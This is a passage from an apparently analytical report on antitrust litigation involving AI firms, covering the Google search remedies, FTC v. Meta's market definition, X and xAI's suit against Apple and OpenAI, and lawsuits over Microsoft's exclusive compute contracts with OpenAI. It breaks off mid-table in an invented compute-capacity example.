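Judge Mehta wrote that he had no expertise in the business of search engines or the engineering of generative AI, so he ordered a technical committee, as the court had done in the Microsoft case. The committee advises the government on which companies should count as qualified competitors and recommends the security and privacy standards they must meet. It does not decide disputes or enforce the judgment. Google wanted the court to decide who qualifies, but the judge left that decision with the government and the states, which must consult the committee. The court kept its power to supervise the judgment as a whole.

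These standards create limited oversight of AI laboratories, although they come from an antitrust judgment about search contracts. A laboratory that wants Google's data must accept regular audits of how it protects that data and prove each year that it still qualifies. It can avoid the audits by not asking for the data. The requirements do not cover the safety of the laboratory's models, so a company could pass every audit and still release a dangerous model.

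The committee also has to reconcile two conflicting aims. Each additional company that receives the data may increase competition, but it also gains access to records of what Google's users searched for and clicked. Strict standards would protect those users but might exclude the small companies that most need the data. A committee of engineers can estimate the security risk, but deciding how much risk to accept for the sake of competition is a policy question. Judge Mehta gave the final decision to officials whose task in this case is to restore competition.

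The work has also been slow to start. The committee's provisions took effect with the judgment in December 2025, and most of the others on 3 February 2026. Google asked the judge to suspend the data and syndication requirements during its appeal. PPC Land reports that he rejected the request as premature because the licence terms, the privacy safeguards and the identity of the recipients were "far from established". The judgment's six-year period has already begun, so each month the committee takes to settle these details leaves rivals less time to use the data.

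## FTC v. Meta and X v. OpenAI: is there a market for chatbots?

Judge Mehta called the chatbot business highly competitive, but he did not have to decide whether chatbots form a relevant market of their own. A lawsuit in Texas raises that question directly. Elon Musk's companies allege that OpenAI and Apple conspired to monopolise chatbots and smartphones by building ChatGPT into the iPhone. The FTC's case against Meta, which also concerned free products whose features kept changing, is a good guide to how a judge might approach the question. The FTC lost because it drew the market too narrowly.

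### The market the FTC proposed

The FTC sued Meta, then called Facebook, in December 2020 over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. It alleged that Meta had bought both companies to protect a monopoly in "personal social networking", or apps for keeping up with friends and family. The agency included only Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and the much smaller MeWe in this market. It left out TikTok and YouTube, which it regarded as entertainment. After a trial, Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled on 18 November 2025 that TikTok and YouTube belonged in the market and that Meta had no monopoly. He did not decide whether the acquisitions had been anticompetitive.

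Facebook and Instagram had changed a great deal since Meta bought Instagram. By January 2025, Americans spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time looking at content from friends. They spent most of the rest watching short videos that were made by strangers and chosen by an algorithm. Meta calls these videos Reels, and they are almost identical to the videos on TikTok and YouTube Shorts.

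Judge Boasberg adapted the hypothetical monopolist test to free apps. He asked whether a company that owned both Facebook and Instagram would profit from making them about 5% worse than they would be under competition, for example by adding more advertisements. He conceded that no evidence measured this directly.

The FTC tried to show that Meta had already made its apps worse, pointing to more advertisements, falling scores in user surveys and fewer posts from friends. The judge answered that the advertisements had become more relevant, that the surveys mostly measured Meta's reputation in the news, and that users saw fewer posts from friends because their friends were posting less. In one experiment, Facebook raised the amount of friends' content in some users' feeds by 20% and cut it by 20% in others', and time on the app hardly changed in either group. By contrast, Instagram users with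 access to Reels spent almost 50% more time on the app than users without it.

He accepted that the apps might have improved more under stronger competition, but thought this would be very hard to prove directly. Anyone who accuses a chatbot maker of degrading its product will have the same difficulty, because if a chatbot gets better every few months, few people will notice that it could have improved faster.

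### What people did when an app disappeared

The judge relied most heavily on five episodes in which an app became unavailable or more costly to use.

| Episode | What changed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube outage, 2018 | YouTube was offline for 90 minutes | Time on Facebook rose 7% |
| India's TikTok ban, 2020 | TikTok became unavailable | After nine months, time on Facebook was up more than 60% and time on Instagram 150% |
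| Meta outage, October 2021 | Facebook and Instagram were offline for several hours | TikTok gained the most time and YouTube came second; Snapchat gained less than a third as much as TikTok |
| US TikTok shutdown, January 2025 | TikTok was offline for about half a day | Instagram use rose 58% or 72% and Facebook use 10% or 12%, depending on the data |
| Payment experiment | Meta's expert paid people to use Facebook or Instagram less | They cut their use by about two-thirds and gave the most time to YouTube |

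Instagram might have grown in India even without the ban, so the economist John List, an expert witness for Meta, built a "synthetic India", a weighted average of other countries whose use of the apps had followed the same pattern as India's before the ban. Over the nine months, Facebook use in the synthetic India did not change, and Instagram use rose by about 25%. If Instagram use started at 100 in both, it would have reached 250 in the real India and 125 in the synthetic one, so the ban roughly doubled it.

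*Economic Experiments Weaken FTC's Case Against Meta* (2025), from ITIF, a think tank that criticised the lawsuit, describes a related way to study TikTok's American shutdown. In a difference-in-differences study, an economist measures how much American users changed their habits and subtracts the change in a similar group that could still use TikTok. The reliability of the result depends on the choice of comparison group. The American figures that Judge Boasberg quoted instead compare the shutdown with the same hours on earlier weekends. Some of the extra time on Instagram may have come from people discussing the shutdown, which was major news.

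Judge Boasberg considered the payment experiment the best evidence. List recruited 6,000 people and tracked their phone use for four weeks. He randomly chose some of them to receive $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram over the next four weeks, while a control group received a fixed weekly sum. Because people might have spent more time on YouTube simply because they already used it a lot, List divided each app's share of the freed time by its share of the person's phone use before the payments began. A ratio above 1 means that people turned to the app more than would be expected from their earlier use.

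Among people who gave up time on Instagram, the ratio was 2.7 for TikTok, 2.5 for YouTube, 2.4 for Facebook and 2.1 for Snapchat. Among those who gave up time on Facebook, it was 4 for Instagram, 2.7 for TikTok, 2.1 for YouTube and 1.9 for Snapchat. This order hurt the FTC's case because its market included Snapchat but excluded TikTok and YouTube, which people treated as closer substitutes.

The order alone does not show how wide the market should be. In the earlier example of a $20 chatbot subscription, a monopolist raised the price of one chatbot by 5% and lost 100 subscribers. The monopolist breaks even if 25 of them move to other chatbots in the group, so the group is still a market even if the other 75 leave it. The FTC's four apps could have passed the same test even if TikTok and YouTube took most of the lost time. An outage shows where people go when they have to leave an app, but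 the test also requires an estimate of how many would leave if the app got slightly worse. The payment experiment has a similar weakness, because a payment large enough to cut use by two-thirds is not comparable to a small price increase.

Judge Boasberg acknowledged these limits, and that India is a different geographic market. He still concluded that TikTok and YouTube constrained Meta, because the shifts were so large and Meta had spent so much in response. Meta estimated in 2021 that downloading TikTok cut users' time on Facebook by 17% to 26%. In 2024 it spent about $4 billion on Reels, which it had created to compete with TikTok. This is strong evidence of competition, but weaker evidence that the competition was enough to deny Meta monopoly power, since a monopolist will also spend heavily to avoid losing customers to an imperfect substitute.

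The FTC invoked the Cellophane Fallacy, arguing that people may have been leaving for TikTok because Meta's apps were already worse than they would have been under competition. The judge answered convincingly that the alleged overcharge consisted mainly of advertisements, and that users who received Facebook without them spent only 7% more time on it. A modest cut in advertising would therefore have done little to keep people from TikTok. He added that the fallacy is a risk only if Meta is a monopolist, which is less convincing because that was the question he was trying to answer.

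The FTC also compared Meta to a town's only supermarket. If it starts selling pet food, it competes with pet shops, but people still have nowhere else to buy groceries. Judge Boasberg replied that users had been leaving for TikTok before Meta launched Reels, so they must have been replacing friends' posts with TikTok videos. The FTC had no experiments of its own to counter Meta's. The judge also doubted the objectivity of the FTC's economist, Scott Hemphill, who had urged the agency to investigate Meta before it hired him.

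### Why the date mattered

Judge Boasberg measured market shares mainly by time spent. Most people use several of these apps, so counting users would make the apps look more equal than they are, and more time on an app means more advertising revenue. With TikTok and YouTube included, Meta had about 30% of the market. With TikTok but not YouTube, Hemphill put Meta's share at 54% of time, 59% of monthly users and 62% of daily users. Courts have generally required at least 65% or 70% for a monopoly, and Meta's share was falling. Including TikTok alone was therefore enough to defeat the FTC's case.

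These were figures for 2025, five years after the FTC had sued. The judge used them because Congress allowed the agency to seek an injunction against a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. A section 2 violation requires monopoly power, so he held that the FTC had to prove that Meta had it now. Under his rule, the FTC cannot obtain an injunction against a company that has lost its monopoly, even if an old acquisition still harms competition. He accepted that the FTC's four apps might have been a separate market in 2020, so the timing rule may have decided the case.

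The FTC appealed to the D.C. Circuit in January 2026 (No. 26-5028). In its opening brief, summarised in MediaPost's *FTC Petitions Appeals Court To Revive Monopoly Charge Against Meta*, the agency argues that it had to prove a monopoly only at the time it sued, which would make TikTok's growth between 2020 and 2025 irrelevant. It also argues that TikTok does not meaningfully serve people who want to share things with friends and family. Twenty-eight states and the District of Columbia support the FTC on timing, according to MLex's *US states file amicus brief in support of FTC in Meta monopoly* (2026). The American Antitrust Institute (2026) asked the court to vacate the judgment and criticised Judge Boasberg for giving decisive weight to experiments on how people shift their time. Meta argued in its August response that friends now supply less than 15% of the posts in Facebook's news feed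 and 5% in Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026).

The FTC probably has a better chance of winning its appeal on timing than on market definition. An appeals court decides questions of law afresh but defers to a trial judge's findings of fact, and Judge Boasberg treated market definition as mainly factual. If the FTC won on timing alone, a court would still have to decide what the market looked like in 2020. The appeals court had not scheduled oral argument when the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Meta on 27 August, and the FTC was still pursuing its appeal in early October.

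### X's case against Apple and OpenAI

X Corp. and xAI, the Musk laboratory that makes the Grok chatbot, sued Apple and OpenAI in Fort Worth on 25 August 2025 (No. 4:25-cv-00914). JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit* reports that the complaint put Apple's share of the American smartphone market at 65% and OpenAI's share of the generative AI chatbot market at 80%. The plaintiffs alleged an unlawful agreement under section 1 of the Sherman Act and a conspiracy to monopolise under section 2, relying partly on the *Microsoft* decision. They asked for an injunction and three times their damages.

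Apple and OpenAI had announced in June 2024 that Apple would build ChatGPT into its software, where it could answer questions put to the voice assistant Siri. The plaintiffs called this an exclusive arrangement that made ChatGPT the only chatbot integrated into the iPhone. They argued that Grok lost users it might have reached through Apple's software, along with conversations that could have been used to train it. This argument resembles the one about click data in the Google search case, but the plaintiffs still have to prove it for chatbots. They also accused Apple of ranking Grok lower in the App Store and delaying its updates.

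Apple said that the deal was not exclusive and that the complaint identified no agreement barring it from working with other chatbots. People could still reach those chatbots through apps and browsers. Later in 2025, Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss the case. CTV News reports that his order was brief and that he warned against reading it as a judgment on the merits. The order therefore does not show whether he thinks chatbots are a market.

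The plaintiffs then sought OpenAI's source code to show that Apple could have integrated Grok, or several chatbots at once. A magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas denied the request in an *Order* (2026) dated 22 January. He found the code irrelevant and thought the plaintiffs could investigate feasibility in other ways. OpenAI had offered not to argue that its source code made integration infeasible, which would have removed one possible explanation for Apple's choice of a single partner.

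In a February filing, OpenAI (2026) accused xAI of deliberately destroying evidence. A former chief financial officer of xAI, who now works for OpenAI, swore that executives discussed Grok's performance against competing products in self-deleting messages, which often disappeared within a week. OpenAI also complained that the plaintiffs had not produced a single internal document on the barriers to entry they say they face. These accusations come from an opponent and rest largely on a witness it employs. If they are true, the court has lost some of the best evidence on market definition. In FTC v. Meta, Judge Boasberg found Meta's ordinary business documents more persuasive than its executives' testimony about whom it regarded as rivals.

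Apple left the case on 14 September 2026. *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims* (Katz, 2026) reports that Judge Pittman permanently dismissed the claims against Apple at the plaintiffs' request, and that the companies did not disclose the terms of their agreement. OpenAI, now the only defendant, asked to see it. If Apple agreed to give Grok a place on the iPhone, OpenAI could argue that its own contract with Apple had never prevented one.

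OpenAI has also asked Judge Pittman for summary judgment on the remaining antitrust claims, arguing that its arrangement with Apple is not exclusive. The plaintiffs responded on 21 October that exclusivity and the extent of foreclosure are disputed facts that a jury should decide, according to Law360 (Koenig, 2026). They can cite Judge Mehta's finding that Google's browser contracts were exclusive in practice, although a Texas court does not have to follow it.

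X and xAI may have more trouble showing that the deal forecloses enough of the market. By their own figures, it would cover at most 65% of smartphones even if every iPhone had the ChatGPT integration. The foreclosed share would be smaller, because iPhone owners can install Grok and many people use chatbots on computers.

On 17 November 2026, Judge Pittman postponed the jury trial by 60 days, to 15 March 2027. As of 26 November, he had not ruled on OpenAI's motion. Infobae (2026) reports that he told the parties to expect no more than three or four days in court. That is very little time for a jury to learn how to define a market; the Google and Meta trials each lasted more than a month.

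### What else could a chatbot user turn to?

The plaintiffs in X v. OpenAI have to prove that general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok form a market. Consumers suing Microsoft also allege a consumer market. Showing that the technology industry talks about chatbots as a category isn't enough. In FTC v. Meta, people in the industry described Facebook and TikTok as different kinds of app, but Judge Boasberg gave more weight to their view that the two competed.

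A search engine with AI-generated answers is probably the most important possible substitute for a chatbot. Google's AI Overviews answer many of the same factual questions for free. Insurance Journal noted that by November 2025 Apple had said it planned to add AI-powered search options. The finding that chatbots were outside the market for search does not settle whether search engines are outside a market for chatbots. A person who wants a fact may be content with Google's answer instead of a chatbot's, even if a person looking for a particular website may find a chatbot a poor replacement for Google.

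Including these answers could greatly reduce OpenAI's share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that chatbots answer 100 million questions a day and ChatGPT handles 80 million of them. If Google's search engine gives another 60 million comparable answers, OpenAI's share drops from 80% to 50%. But people also use chatbots to draft letters, analyse documents and talk through problems. The plaintiffs could borrow the FTC's supermarket argument and say that competition over factual questions does not hold down the price of these other uses. The argument may work better here than it did against Meta, because TikTok replaced some of the time people had spent on friends' posts, while search results cannot replace a chatbot for tasks such as rewriting a letter.

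Coding tools are less likely to belong in the same market as consumer chatbots, even if they run on the same models. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan a holiday will not switch to a programming tool because the chatbot's subscription goes up by a dollar. Programmers might form a separate market if a laboratory could charge them more without losing them. The FTC made a similar argument about Facebook users who especially valued friends' posts, claiming that Meta showed them more advertisements. Judge Boasberg rejected it because the evidence did not support the claim and the FTC's economist could not measure a significant difference in price. Coding tools often have actual prices, so evidence of a price difference should be easier to collect.

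Business interfaces, often called APIs, let software companies send text to a laboratory's model and pay for what they use. Most consumers would not use an API directly, but APIs could still limit a chatbot maker's power by making it easier for others to enter the market. Under the *Brown Shoe* indicators, Judge Boasberg asked how much TikTok and YouTube would have to change to offer an app like Facebook, and found that they already had the technology and the users. A start-up that rents a model through an API has the technology but still has to attract users.

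Open-weight models, which anyone can download for free and run, have little appeal to someone who already uses a free chatbot, especially if running them takes skill and expensive hardware. Such a model becomes a realistic substitute when a company hosts it in an easy-to-use app, and that app should count as a chatbot like any other. Download figures are poor evidence of competition, since a single copy might serve millions of people or nobody.

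### Data that could settle the question

Outages could also help test whether chatbots form a separate market. During the American TikTok shutdown, YouTube identified people who tried to open TikTok, found it offline and opened another app within five minutes. The same method would show whether people who cannot reach ChatGPT open Gemini, Grok or Google Search. If more of them choose Google Search than Grok, the plaintiffs' market would include their own product, Grok, but exclude a closer substitute for ChatGPT, which is the problem the FTC had with Snapchat. A short outage may understate switching, however, because a person who wants help with a report can often wait an hour.

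Chatbot subscriptions allow an experiment that was not possible with Facebook. A laboratory could charge a random group of subscribers $21 instead of $20 for several months and record how many cancel and what they use next. An outage study shows neither how many users would leave nor what share of them would move to another chatbot. The laboratory could also lower the daily message limit for a random group of free users. The data would come from a defendant with an interest in the result, so the plaintiffs would need access to the raw records as well as the conclusions.

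Market shares also depend on what is counted. Time spent was a suitable measure for Meta because more time meant more advertising revenue, but it suits chatbots less well because a better chatbot may finish a task faster. Adding up users double-counts people who use several chatbots, and counting messages gives a one-line question the same weight as a day's programming work. Revenue is a reasonable measure for paid subscriptions but leaves out free use. A court would therefore probably want to compare several measures, as Judge Boasberg did.

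The available figures are weak evidence of how fast market shares are changing. The complaint's figure of 80% came eight months after OpenAI's estimate of about 85%, but the two come from opposing parties and may not measure the same thing, so they do not establish a decline. Even a five-point decline would be small in a business where developers kept overtaking one another. The plaintiffs could argue that habit, brand or distribution must be protecting ChatGPT, because the quality of its model alone would not explain such a stable lead.

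The trial date is almost 19 months after the complaint, so shares from 2025 may no longer describe the market. TikTok had 93 million monthly American users in September 2020, shortly before the FTC sued Meta, and more than 170 million by early 2025. The jury in Texas will need monthly figures for the whole period. Judge Boasberg's timing rule comes from a statute on injunctions sought by the FTC, so it should not prevent a private company from claiming damages for an earlier period. If OpenAI's share fell to 50% by the trial, the plaintiffs could still seek damages for the months when it was higher, but would find it harder to justify an injunction against future deals.

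## Two lawsuits over Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI

The Texas case concerns how ChatGPT reaches its users, while two lawsuits in northern California concern the compute it runs on. Microsoft supplied that compute for years under an exclusive contract. In Bryant v. Microsoft, ChatGPT subscribers allege that they paid too much because Microsoft kept OpenAI short of compute. In Musk v. OpenAI, Elon Musk also challenges the exclusive contracts, but as the founder of a laboratory that competes with OpenAI. These theories are hard to reconcile, because if the contract left OpenAI short of chips, it may well have left more for OpenAI's rivals.

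### The terms of the partnership

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, when it committed $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Much of the money took the form of credits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The law firm Bathaee Dunne's *Class Action Complaint* (2025), filed for the ChatGPT subscribers, pieces together the terms from press releases and news reports. OpenAI had been one of the largest customers of Google's cloud, but it then moved most of its work to Azure. By May 2020, Microsoft had built OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 AI processors.

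Microsoft put in another $2 billion over the next few years and announced a much larger investment in January 2023, two months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Azure was to run all of OpenAI's research, products and API. In return for about $13 billion in all, Microsoft took 20% of OpenAI's revenue and could use OpenAI's technology in its own products, including Copilot, an AI assistant that competes with ChatGPT. Microsoft paid OpenAI about 20% of what it earned by selling OpenAI's models to Azure customers, but nothing from Copilot.

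The partnership was to last until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI describes as AI that is generally smarter than humans. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the companies had agreed to define it as systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits. OpenAI was losing money and seemed unlikely to make a profit before 2029, so the subscribers' lawyers call the agreement effectively perpetual.

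The contracts' exclusivity terms limited where OpenAI could rent compute and which cloud companies could sell its models. The limit on compute loosened in 2025. Reuters reported on 10 June that OpenAI planned to add Google as a supplier under a deal completed in May, and OpenAI secured more capacity from Oracle in September. A month later, OpenAI reorganised its business and gave Microsoft a 27% stake, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Microsoft lose last chance to avoid a trial with Elon Musk*. The limit on sales ended on 27 April 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models, which lets OpenAI make deals with cloud rivals such as Amazon. In exchange, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue from the OpenAI products it resells.

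### How a supplier could starve a rival

Eleven ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft, but not OpenAI, on 13 October 2025 (No. 5:25-cv-08733). They asked to represent everyone in the United States who had bought a subscription since the launch.

The lawyers' theory is based on the compute a chatbot uses every time it answers a question. Developers who use OpenAI's models through the API pay by the token, a small piece of text such as a word, so a shortage of compute can raise the price they pay. Most subscribers pay a flat $20 a month, and the lawyers argue that for them the shortage means slower answers, tighter limits and delayed features. They allege that Microsoft caused the shortage by refusing to expand OpenAI's supply while holding it to the exclusive contract, which gave Microsoft time to develop Copilot. Microsoft sold the version of Copilot for office workers at $30 a month.

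OpenAI did ration its products. In October 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, partly blamed a lack of compute for a delay in letting ChatGPT's voice feature respond to what a phone's camera is showing. In February 2025, OpenAI at first offered its new GPT-4.5 model only to subscribers paying $200 a month, because it had run out of processors. A month later, it limited how many images users could generate.

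A general shortage of chips would have produced the same delays. Bathaee Dunne themselves allege that Nvidia's best processors were scarce and that Microsoft controlled more of them than any other company, including Google. If that is true, OpenAI might have had even less compute without Microsoft. The lawyers reply that OpenAI could have bought the missing capacity from another cloud company, and its later deals with Google and Oracle partly support this. But those deals show only that capacity was available in 2025, and OpenAI would have needed it in 2023.

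The subscribers define the market as "consumer generative AI" in the United States. It consists of cloud-based chatbots that handle text, images and other media: ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, Grok, Perplexity and DeepSeek. It excludes open models that people run on their own computers. The lawyers rely on the *Brown Shoe* indicators, arguing among other things that the industry treats chatbots as a category.

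Their market shares come from two sources whose figures differ widely. The web analytics company Statcounter gave ChatGPT 82.65% in July 2025, Copilot 4.59% and Gemini 2.19%. In August, the marketing firm First Page Sage gave ChatGPT 60.4%, Copilot 14.1% and Gemini 13.5%. Gemini's share cannot plausibly have grown sixfold in a month, so the two firms were probably measuring different things. Both figures for ChatGPT are high, but a court would want to know what each one measures.

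The market shares also help test Microsoft's motive. Microsoft took 20% of OpenAI's revenue, so it lost $4 a month whenever a $20 subscriber left, as well as any profit on the compute. It gained only if enough of those people moved to Copilot. If people who leave ChatGPT choose among the other chatbots in proportion to their market shares, Copilot would attract 26% of them on Statcounter's figures and 36% on First Page Sage's. Microsoft would need a monthly profit of $11 to $15 on each new Copilot user to replace the lost revenue share. A $30 monthly subscription could yield that much, but someone who gives up a $20 chatbot is unlikely to buy office software for a business.

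The theory makes more sense if the shortage raised prices across the whole market, as the subscribers allege, because Microsoft would then have earned more on every Copilot sale. In motions filed in December 2025, Microsoft called the lawsuit devoid of fact and economic sense (Riley, 2025, *Microsoft Seeks To Exit ChatGPT Users' OpenAI Antitrust Suit*).

### A supply contract or a pact between rivals?

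The subscribers sued under section 1 of the Sherman Act and asked the court to apply the per se rule. They argue that Microsoft and OpenAI both sell chatbots, so a contract that limits OpenAI's output is an agreement between competitors to restrict supply, which has the same effect as fixing a price. If the court accepted this argument, Microsoft could not defend the contract by pointing to its benefits.

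The argument is weak because Microsoft and OpenAI were also supplier and customer, and the restriction concerned what one bought from the other. They agreed on exclusivity in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT was released. Microsoft was already developing its own language model, Turing, but the agreement was still very different from one between two chatbot sellers to limit production. A judge would probably apply the rule of reason, which the subscribers invoke as an alternative.

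Under that rule, Microsoft has an obvious justification. It paid for data centres and a supercomputer that OpenAI needed, and it would have been reluctant to build them if OpenAI could take its business to Google once they were ready. The buyer in *Tampa Electric* wanted an assured supply of coal, whereas Microsoft, as the supplier, wanted assured demand. The subscribers allege that the exclusivity had no legitimate purpose, which is hard to believe of the 2019 contract. Their argument is better for later years, when OpenAI was short of compute and Microsoft could have let it buy the shortfall elsewhere and still filled its own data centres.

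### Prices 136 times higher

The lawsuit's claim that OpenAI's token prices were 100 to 200 times those of its competitors in early 2025 comes largely from a YouTube video by Theo Browne, who covers AI and programming. The table gives prices per million tokens in March 2025. Input is the text a developer sends to the model, and output is the text the model returns.

| Model | Input | Output | Input price of o1-pro as a multiple |
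|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-pro | $150 | $600 | 1 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | $1.10 | $4.40 | 136 |
| Anthropic Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $3 | $15 | 50 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $0.55 | $2.19 | 273 |
| Google Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.10 | $0.40 | 1,500 |

Browne got the figure of 136 by dividing the price of OpenAI's o1-pro by that of its o3-mini, which he considered the better model when set to reason at length. OpenAI was therefore selling the model he preferred for less than 1% of o1-pro's price while the contract with Microsoft was still in force. This undermines the subscribers' claim that the contract put a floor under OpenAI's prices.

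OpenAI's o3-mini cost about twice as much as DeepSeek R1. The lawyers point out that the real gap was wider, because developers also pay for the extra tokens o3-mini uses to reason before it answers. Even so, price differences of two or three times are ordinary in a market where products differ in quality. The price of o1-pro mainly shows that OpenAI kept offering an expensive model that few developers had reason to use.

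### The price cut of June 2025

On 10 June 2025, the day Reuters reported the Google deal, Altman announced an 80% cut in the token price of o3, then OpenAI's most powerful reasoning model. The price of a million input tokens fell from $10 to $2. The subscribers' lawyers call this a natural experiment, meaning an event outside the researchers' control that changes one condition and leaves the others unchanged. They argue that because OpenAI's price fell as soon as it gained access to another supplier, the contract must have been keeping the price up.

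An 80% cut is too small to support the claim, because a model that cost 136 times as much as its rivals would still cost 27 times as much. OpenAI's prices seem to reach the market level in June only because the lawyers start with the price of o1-pro and end with the price of o3, a different model.

The timing is also less exact than the lawyers suggest. OpenAI had completed the Google deal in May, but Reuters wrote only that it planned to use Google's cloud, so the new capacity may not have been running when the price fell. OpenAI could have cut its price in anticipation, but the cut would then be evidence of the compute it expected, not the compute it had. Reuters also described the deal as OpenAI's latest move to find suppliers besides Microsoft, after the Stargate data-centre project, so Microsoft's exclusivity probably did not end all at once on 10 June.

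Competition may also explain the June price cut. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and analysts at the brokerage Bernstein estimated that it cost 20 to 40 times less than OpenAI's equivalent models. Google offered cheaper versions of Gemini. OpenAI cut some prices in February, four months before the Google deal became public, which shows that it could respond to competition under the Microsoft contract. The June cut may have been a late response to the same pressure. Better engineering could also have lowered the cost of running o3, since DeepSeek had just shown how much compute more efficient methods could save.

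An economist could separate these causes with the difference-in-differences method that came up in the Meta case. Suppose comparable models from laboratories that could rent from any cloud became 60% cheaper over the same months. Competition and engineering alone would then have brought o3 from $10 to $4, and the Google deal could account for at most the remaining drop from $4 to $2. The comparison would be imperfect because a price cut by OpenAI also puts pressure on its rivals' prices. OpenAI's requests for more capacity, Microsoft's answers, and other clouds' offers at the time would be better evidence.

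Even if the plaintiffs convincingly linked the Google deal to the token price, they would still have to show that subscribers overpaid. Subscribers bought monthly plans, and the price of the ordinary plan hardly changed. One plaintiff was paying $20 when she cancelled around June 2024, and another, a subscriber since February 2023, was paying $20 when she sued in October 2025. Their lawyers therefore have to argue that $20 bought more after June 2025. They cite the release of GPT-5, a new coding tool and a new version of the video generator Sora. But OpenAI had also released new models every few months under the exclusive contract, and someone would have to estimate how much better the service would have been with more compute. Judge Boasberg found this kind of comparison very hard to make in FTC v. Meta.

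The class that seeks antitrust damages covers subscriptions bought up to 1 February 2025. The lawyers chose that date because they say DeepSeek's arrival around that time weakened the barrier that had protected OpenAI. The price cut came four months after the damages period ended, in a market the lawyers describe as more competitive. They would have to use it to estimate an overcharge in 2023 and 2024, when OpenAI had different models and fewer rivals.

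### The September 2026 ruling

Microsoft asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to dismiss the case or send it to private arbitration, which would have kept it out of court. The arbitration clause was in OpenAI's user terms. At a hearing on 9 April 2026, Microsoft called the subscribers' injury indirect and speculative, according to Miller's *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed* (2026).

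Under the Supreme Court's 1977 decision in *Illinois Brick*, customers can generally claim federal antitrust damages only from the company that sold to them, not from one further up the supply chain. The subscribers are indirect purchasers from Microsoft, because they paid OpenAI and OpenAI paid Microsoft. An exception may apply if OpenAI was part of the illegal agreement, which gives the subscribers another reason to describe the contract as a pact between competitors. If Microsoft simply overcharged OpenAI or undersupplied it, OpenAI is the more natural plaintiff. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour.

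Dreid (2026) reported on 28 September, in *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*, that Judge Pitts had refused to send the case to arbitration but had dismissed the antitrust claim. Dreid describes the lawsuit as trimmed, so part of it appears to remain. The subscribers had also sought restitution under California's unfair competition law for purchases up to 10 June 2025. Federal judges often let plaintiffs correct a complaint after a first dismissal. The subscribers could strengthen theirs by stating how much compute OpenAI asked for, how much Microsoft withheld and who else could have supplied it.

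The judge dismissed the subscribers' suit even while having to take their alleged facts as true, but the dismissal does not establish that the contract was lawful. A laboratory that could not buy enough compute, or a cloud company that could not sell to OpenAI, could allege a more direct injury than a ChatGPT subscriber could.

### Musk's antitrust claims

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, gave it $38 million and later started xAI. He sued over OpenAI's change from a charity into a business. In May 2026, a jury in Oakland quickly rejected his claims that OpenAI, Microsoft and two OpenAI executives had breached a charitable trust. Swift (2026) reports in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that his lawyers began preparing an appeal and a possible second phase on antitrust.

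The antitrust claims concern limits on investors, exclusive licensing, exclusive compute and shared directors. Musk alleges that OpenAI discouraged its investors from funding rival laboratories. Such a condition could limit rivals' access to capital, as a default contract limits their access to users. If the investors agreed with one another to boycott xAI, a court might apply the per se rule. If each made a separate promise to OpenAI, the court would probably apply the rule of reason and ask what share of the money available to frontier laboratories those promises covered.

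That share is hard to calculate, because sovereign funds, technology companies and stock markets can all finance a laboratory. In the Google search case, Judge Mehta found that capital was plentiful. OpenAI could also argue that it doesn't want investors who see its plans and finances to share them with a rival. But it could protect that information by withholding it from anyone who also funds a competitor, so banning the investment itself goes further than necessary.

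Musk's objection to Microsoft's exclusive licence is weakened by the rule that a private plaintiff must show an injury of the kind antitrust law is meant to prevent. The licence mainly harmed other cloud companies, which could not sell OpenAI's models, and customers who wanted those models on another cloud. A laboratory such as xAI may even have gained from it, because a cloud company that cannot offer OpenAI's models has more reason to offer xAI's Grok.

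Musk's claim about exclusive compute raises the same problem and directly conflicts with the subscribers' theory. If OpenAI could rent only from Microsoft, every other cloud company had more capacity left for everyone else. The contract would have hurt xAI only if it also reserved Microsoft's capacity for OpenAI, or gave OpenAI such low prices that rivals could not keep up. Antitrust law usually tries to protect low prices. xAI also does not depend on rented compute. By January 2025, it was building Colossus, a cluster of more than 100,000 Nvidia processors. Musk had earlier sent xAI thousands of processors that Nvidia had reserved for his car company, Tesla. That is good evidence that chips were scarce, and also that xAI could get them without Microsoft.

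The claim about shared directors falls under section 8 of the Clayton Act, which requires no proof of an effect on prices or output but applies only to competitors. Microsoft supplied OpenAI through Azure and competed with it through Copilot, so the result depends on which part of Microsoft's business one considers. The statute names directors and officers, so it is less clear that it covers an investor's representative who attends board meetings without a vote. The usual remedy is for the person to leave one of the boards, so a court has little to order if the person has already left.

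Laboratories compete strongly with each other, which is an obstacle to all the claims except the one about directors. Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek all raised money, obtained compute and released competitive models while Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI were in force. Musk could answer that xAI would have grown faster without the restraints. But under the rule of reason he has to show harm to competition in the market, and a delay to one well-funded competitor is weak evidence of that.

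### An example with invented capacity figures

Suppose three cloud companies will have 1,000 units of compute suitable for frontier models next year. Existing customers and the companies' own products have already taken 700 units.

| Cloud company | Total capacity | Already taken | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 320 | 180 |
| B | 300 | 220 | 80 |
| C | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |

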